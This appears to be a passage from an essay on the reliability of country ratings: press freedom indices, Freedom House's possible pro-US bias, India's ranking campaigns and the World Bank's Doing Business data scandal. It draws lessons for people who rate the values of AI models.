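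Experts' ratings can depend on where the experts come from. In Bush and Platas (2024), *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, Ugandan experts rated Uganda as significantly more democratic than foreign experts did. Bush and Platas also studied nearly 2,300 raters from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), an academic project that measures democracy worldwide, and found that on most measures raters scored their own country more favourably than outsiders did. National pride is one possible reason, but local experts also read different news and may have a different idea of democracy. Bush and Platas don't say which group is more accurate. Either way, RSF could change a country's score by changing the mix of local and foreign experts, even if every expert were honest.

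### Comparing the raters

Press freedom raters agree with one another much more than ESG raters do. Freedom House, a Washington organisation founded to promote democracy, began rating press freedom in 1980. Becker and Vlad found that its scores and RSF's correlated at 0.83 on average between 2002 and 2008. By the same rough conversion as for ESG ratings, the two would put about 19% of country pairs in opposite orders, compared with 32% for an average pair of ESG raters.

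Ruohonen (2021), in *Reassessing Measures for Press Freedom*, found even closer agreement among eight measures from RSF, Freedom House and V-Dem for 147 countries. A single underlying scale accounted for about 95% of the variation among countries in a typical year. Ruohonen concludes that researchers could use any one of the eight in place of the others.

One reason is probably that press freedom has clearer violations than "sustainability" does. As Ruohonen notes, journalists almost everywhere would presumably agree that censorship, harassment and violence count against it. The scores also cover countries as different as Norway and Eritrea, which any sensible measure would separate. Leading AI models may be much closer together on political balance, so equally careful raters could agree less about them.

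Ruohonen points out that all eight measures could be consistent with one another and still fail to measure press freedom properly. Bush and Platas suggest that foreign experts may rely on other published ratings when they judge a country, so the measures may not be fully independent.

The remaining differences make sense, because RSF puts more emphasis on attacks on journalists and Freedom House takes a broader view. The public's view seems closer to that of Freedom House, whose scores correlated at 0.74 with people's answers to Gallup. Both organisations use the words "press freedom", but readers need to see their questions to know what each one means.

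### Did Freedom House favour American allies?

Freedom House also publishes *Freedom in the World*, which has rated countries' political rights and civil liberties since the 1970s. For most of its first two decades, the social scientist Raymond Gastil produced the ratings almost alone, with uncredited help from his wife, Jeanette. In *Should we trust democracy ratings?*, a 2017 Washington Post article, the political scientist Sarah Bush quotes Gastil describing his method as "hunches and intuitions." Bush found that countries aligned with US foreign policy tended to score better in Freedom House's ratings than in Polity's, a measure of democracy that many academics use.

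Nils Steiner tested for this bias by comparing Freedom House's ratings with several other measures of democracy. If Freedom House's errors were random, the differences should be unrelated to a country's relations with Washington. Before 1988 they were related, and Steiner calls the evidence of a substantial bias strong and consistent. From 1989 the results were weaker and depended more on how he measured ties to the United States. Steiner considers it very implausible that the pattern arose because Freedom House measured democracy better than the others and the United States prefers democratic friends. The pattern appears in comparisons with several measures of democracy and for several kinds of tie.

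Steiner's later data mostly stop in 2000. Royce's *Freedom House Ratings’ Distortion by US Attitude* extends the analysis to 2018 and estimates that the bias was about half as strong as the effect of a country's actual political system. This result needs more caution because Royce works at a university in Moscow, and Russia has banned Freedom House as an "undesirable" organisation. Royce also rejects V-Dem as a benchmark, partly because it gives Russia a lower score than Qatar.

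Freedom House has changed a good deal since Gastil's time. Its 2025 survey involved 132 analysts and about 40 advisers, according to *Freedom in the World Research Methodology* (2025). It has also lowered the score of its own country, the US, by 12 points out of 100 in 20 years, Democracy Without Borders reports. But a rater can be hard on its own government and still favor that government's allies. Freedom House's funding is also a concern, because the US government supplied between 85% and 94% of it each year from 2012–13 to 2020–21, by Royce's calculation. Freedom House says it pays for its surveys from separate sources.

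The US government uses the ratings to help decide which countries qualify for aid from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, which had paid out more than $10 billion by 2017. A biased rating could therefore cost a poor country aid money. Bush and Platas report that 95% of country indicators of this kind come from organisations based in Europe, North America and other rich regions, and nearly half come from the United States.

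### India's two campaigns

India has tried to raise its rank in both the press freedom index and Doing Business, with very different results. In 2020 the government set up an Index Monitoring Cell to improve its press freedom rank. Indian Currents reports that most of the cell's 13 members were officials, and says this choice showed how little the government understood RSF's methods. The journalist P. Sainath, who was also a member, formally dissented from the cell's draft report.

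The cell did propose real reforms, including an end to criminal penalties for defamation, but India kept criminal defamation in the new penal code that took effect in 2024. The government also rejected the index. Anurag Thakur, then the information minister, told parliament that the index used a very small sample, gave too little weight to the "fundamentals of democracy" and had a questionable and opaque method.

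India ranked 150th in 2022, 161st in 2023, 159th in 2024, 151st in 2025 and 157th in 2026. Its rank improved in 2024 even though its score fell from 36.62 to 31.28, as Indian Printer & Publisher's *Press freedom* (2024) reported. Other countries' scores had fallen further. An official whose job was to raise the rank could have reported success. RSF itself called such rises misleading, and gave Hong Kong as another example.

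Al Jazeera reported in March 2024 that the Indian government had asked the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank that works closely with it, to develop a democracy index after several foreign raters had downgraded India. More raters would be welcome, since most country indicators come from a few rich countries. But an index that a government commissions because it dislikes its scores on other indices is unlikely to convince anyone outside that government. Similarly, few people would trust a ranking of AI models' values if a developer commissioned it after its own model came last in another ranking.

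On Doing Business, India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

### Doing Business

The World Bank began publishing Doing Business in 2003 and soon added an overall rank. The last edition ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a business, averaging scores on ten topics such as starting a company, getting electricity and paying taxes.

*The Power of Ranking* (2019), by Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, found that governments changed their business regulations in response to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to do so. The bank had no authority over these regulations. Its influence seems to have come partly from investors. In an experiment, a country's rank appeared to affect how professional investors saw the country. In India, several ministries worked for years to raise the country's rank, and the central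 government began ranking Indian states in the same way. In 2012, Vladimir Putin set a target of raising Russia from 120th to 20th by 2018. Russia eventually reached 28th.

This is much stronger evidence of influence than anything available for the press freedom index. The same Indian government tried to rise in both rankings, so the difference probably lies in what it stood to gain and had to give up for each. Simpler permits might attract investment at little political risk to ministers, while a freer press would have made ministers easier to criticise. AI companies have similarly improved their disclosures after a poor safety grade but weakened their promises to pause development.

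Many of the reforms may have changed little in practice. Doing Business mostly asked lawyers and other experts what the rules required of a standard imaginary company, and in most countries it looked only at the largest city. For India it covered Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform in those two cities could raise the whole country's rank. *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, 2015) compared the official times for permits and similar procedures with the times firms reported in surveys, and found that the official times were a poor guide to what firms experienced. A government could therefore raise its rank by changing the law without shortening the wait for most businesses.

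The World Bank also changed results in its own ranking, Doing Business. In 2020 the bank found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. With correct data, China would have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th. In September 2021, investigators from the law firm WilmerHale reported that staff had changed China's data under pressure from the bank's leaders, who were seeking more capital from member countries, including China, at the time. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive when the data were changed, denied wrongdoing. The bank ended Doing Business the month the investigators reported.

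This failure came mainly from conflicts of interest, not the formula. The ranked countries owned and funded the bank that produced the ranking, and some paid it for advice on their business rules. The EU's new law on ESG ratings forbids the same legal entity from providing both ratings and consulting.

The bank's replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores each economy from 0 to 100 on ten topics and on three pillars: the quality of regulations, the public services that support them, and how efficiently the system works. It surveys firms as well as experts, so reforms that change only the law should raise scores less. It gives no overall score or rank, so ministers no longer have an official world position to announce. Journalists can still average the three pillars, as they could average the scores in any profile of an AI model.

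### Who can answer back

Raters of AI models can fairly easily adopt RSF's best practices by ranking models on one value, naming that value in the title, and publishing the questions and the formula. Because RSF publishes its formula, its critics can work out exactly how much a killing counts and dispute that weight. Raters also need enough independence to publish unwelcome results. A company that sells evaluations to developers, or relies on them for early access to models, has some of the World Bank's conflict of interest.

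An overall rank encourages cosmetic changes, as Doing Business did, and AI developers can make such changes much faster than governments can. With separate scores, like those Business Ready publishes, a developer at least has to improve each one.

But countries have citizens who can confirm or dispute a score. Indian journalists know whether the police harass them. They can challenge the government in court, opposition parties can quote the index in parliament, and voters can eventually vote the government out. An elected government can reply that its voters chose the policies a foreign rater dislikes.

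Unlike a country, an AI model has no citizens. Its developer answers for it and has a commercial interest in the result. No electorate approved the developer's choices, so the objection that outside raters override voters is weaker for models than for countries. But users can't judge whether a score is fair as easily as citizens can, because each user sees only a few conversations. Raters can partly make up for this by publishing the models' full answers and by letting developers report factual errors before publication, as Europe's ESG rules do for companies.
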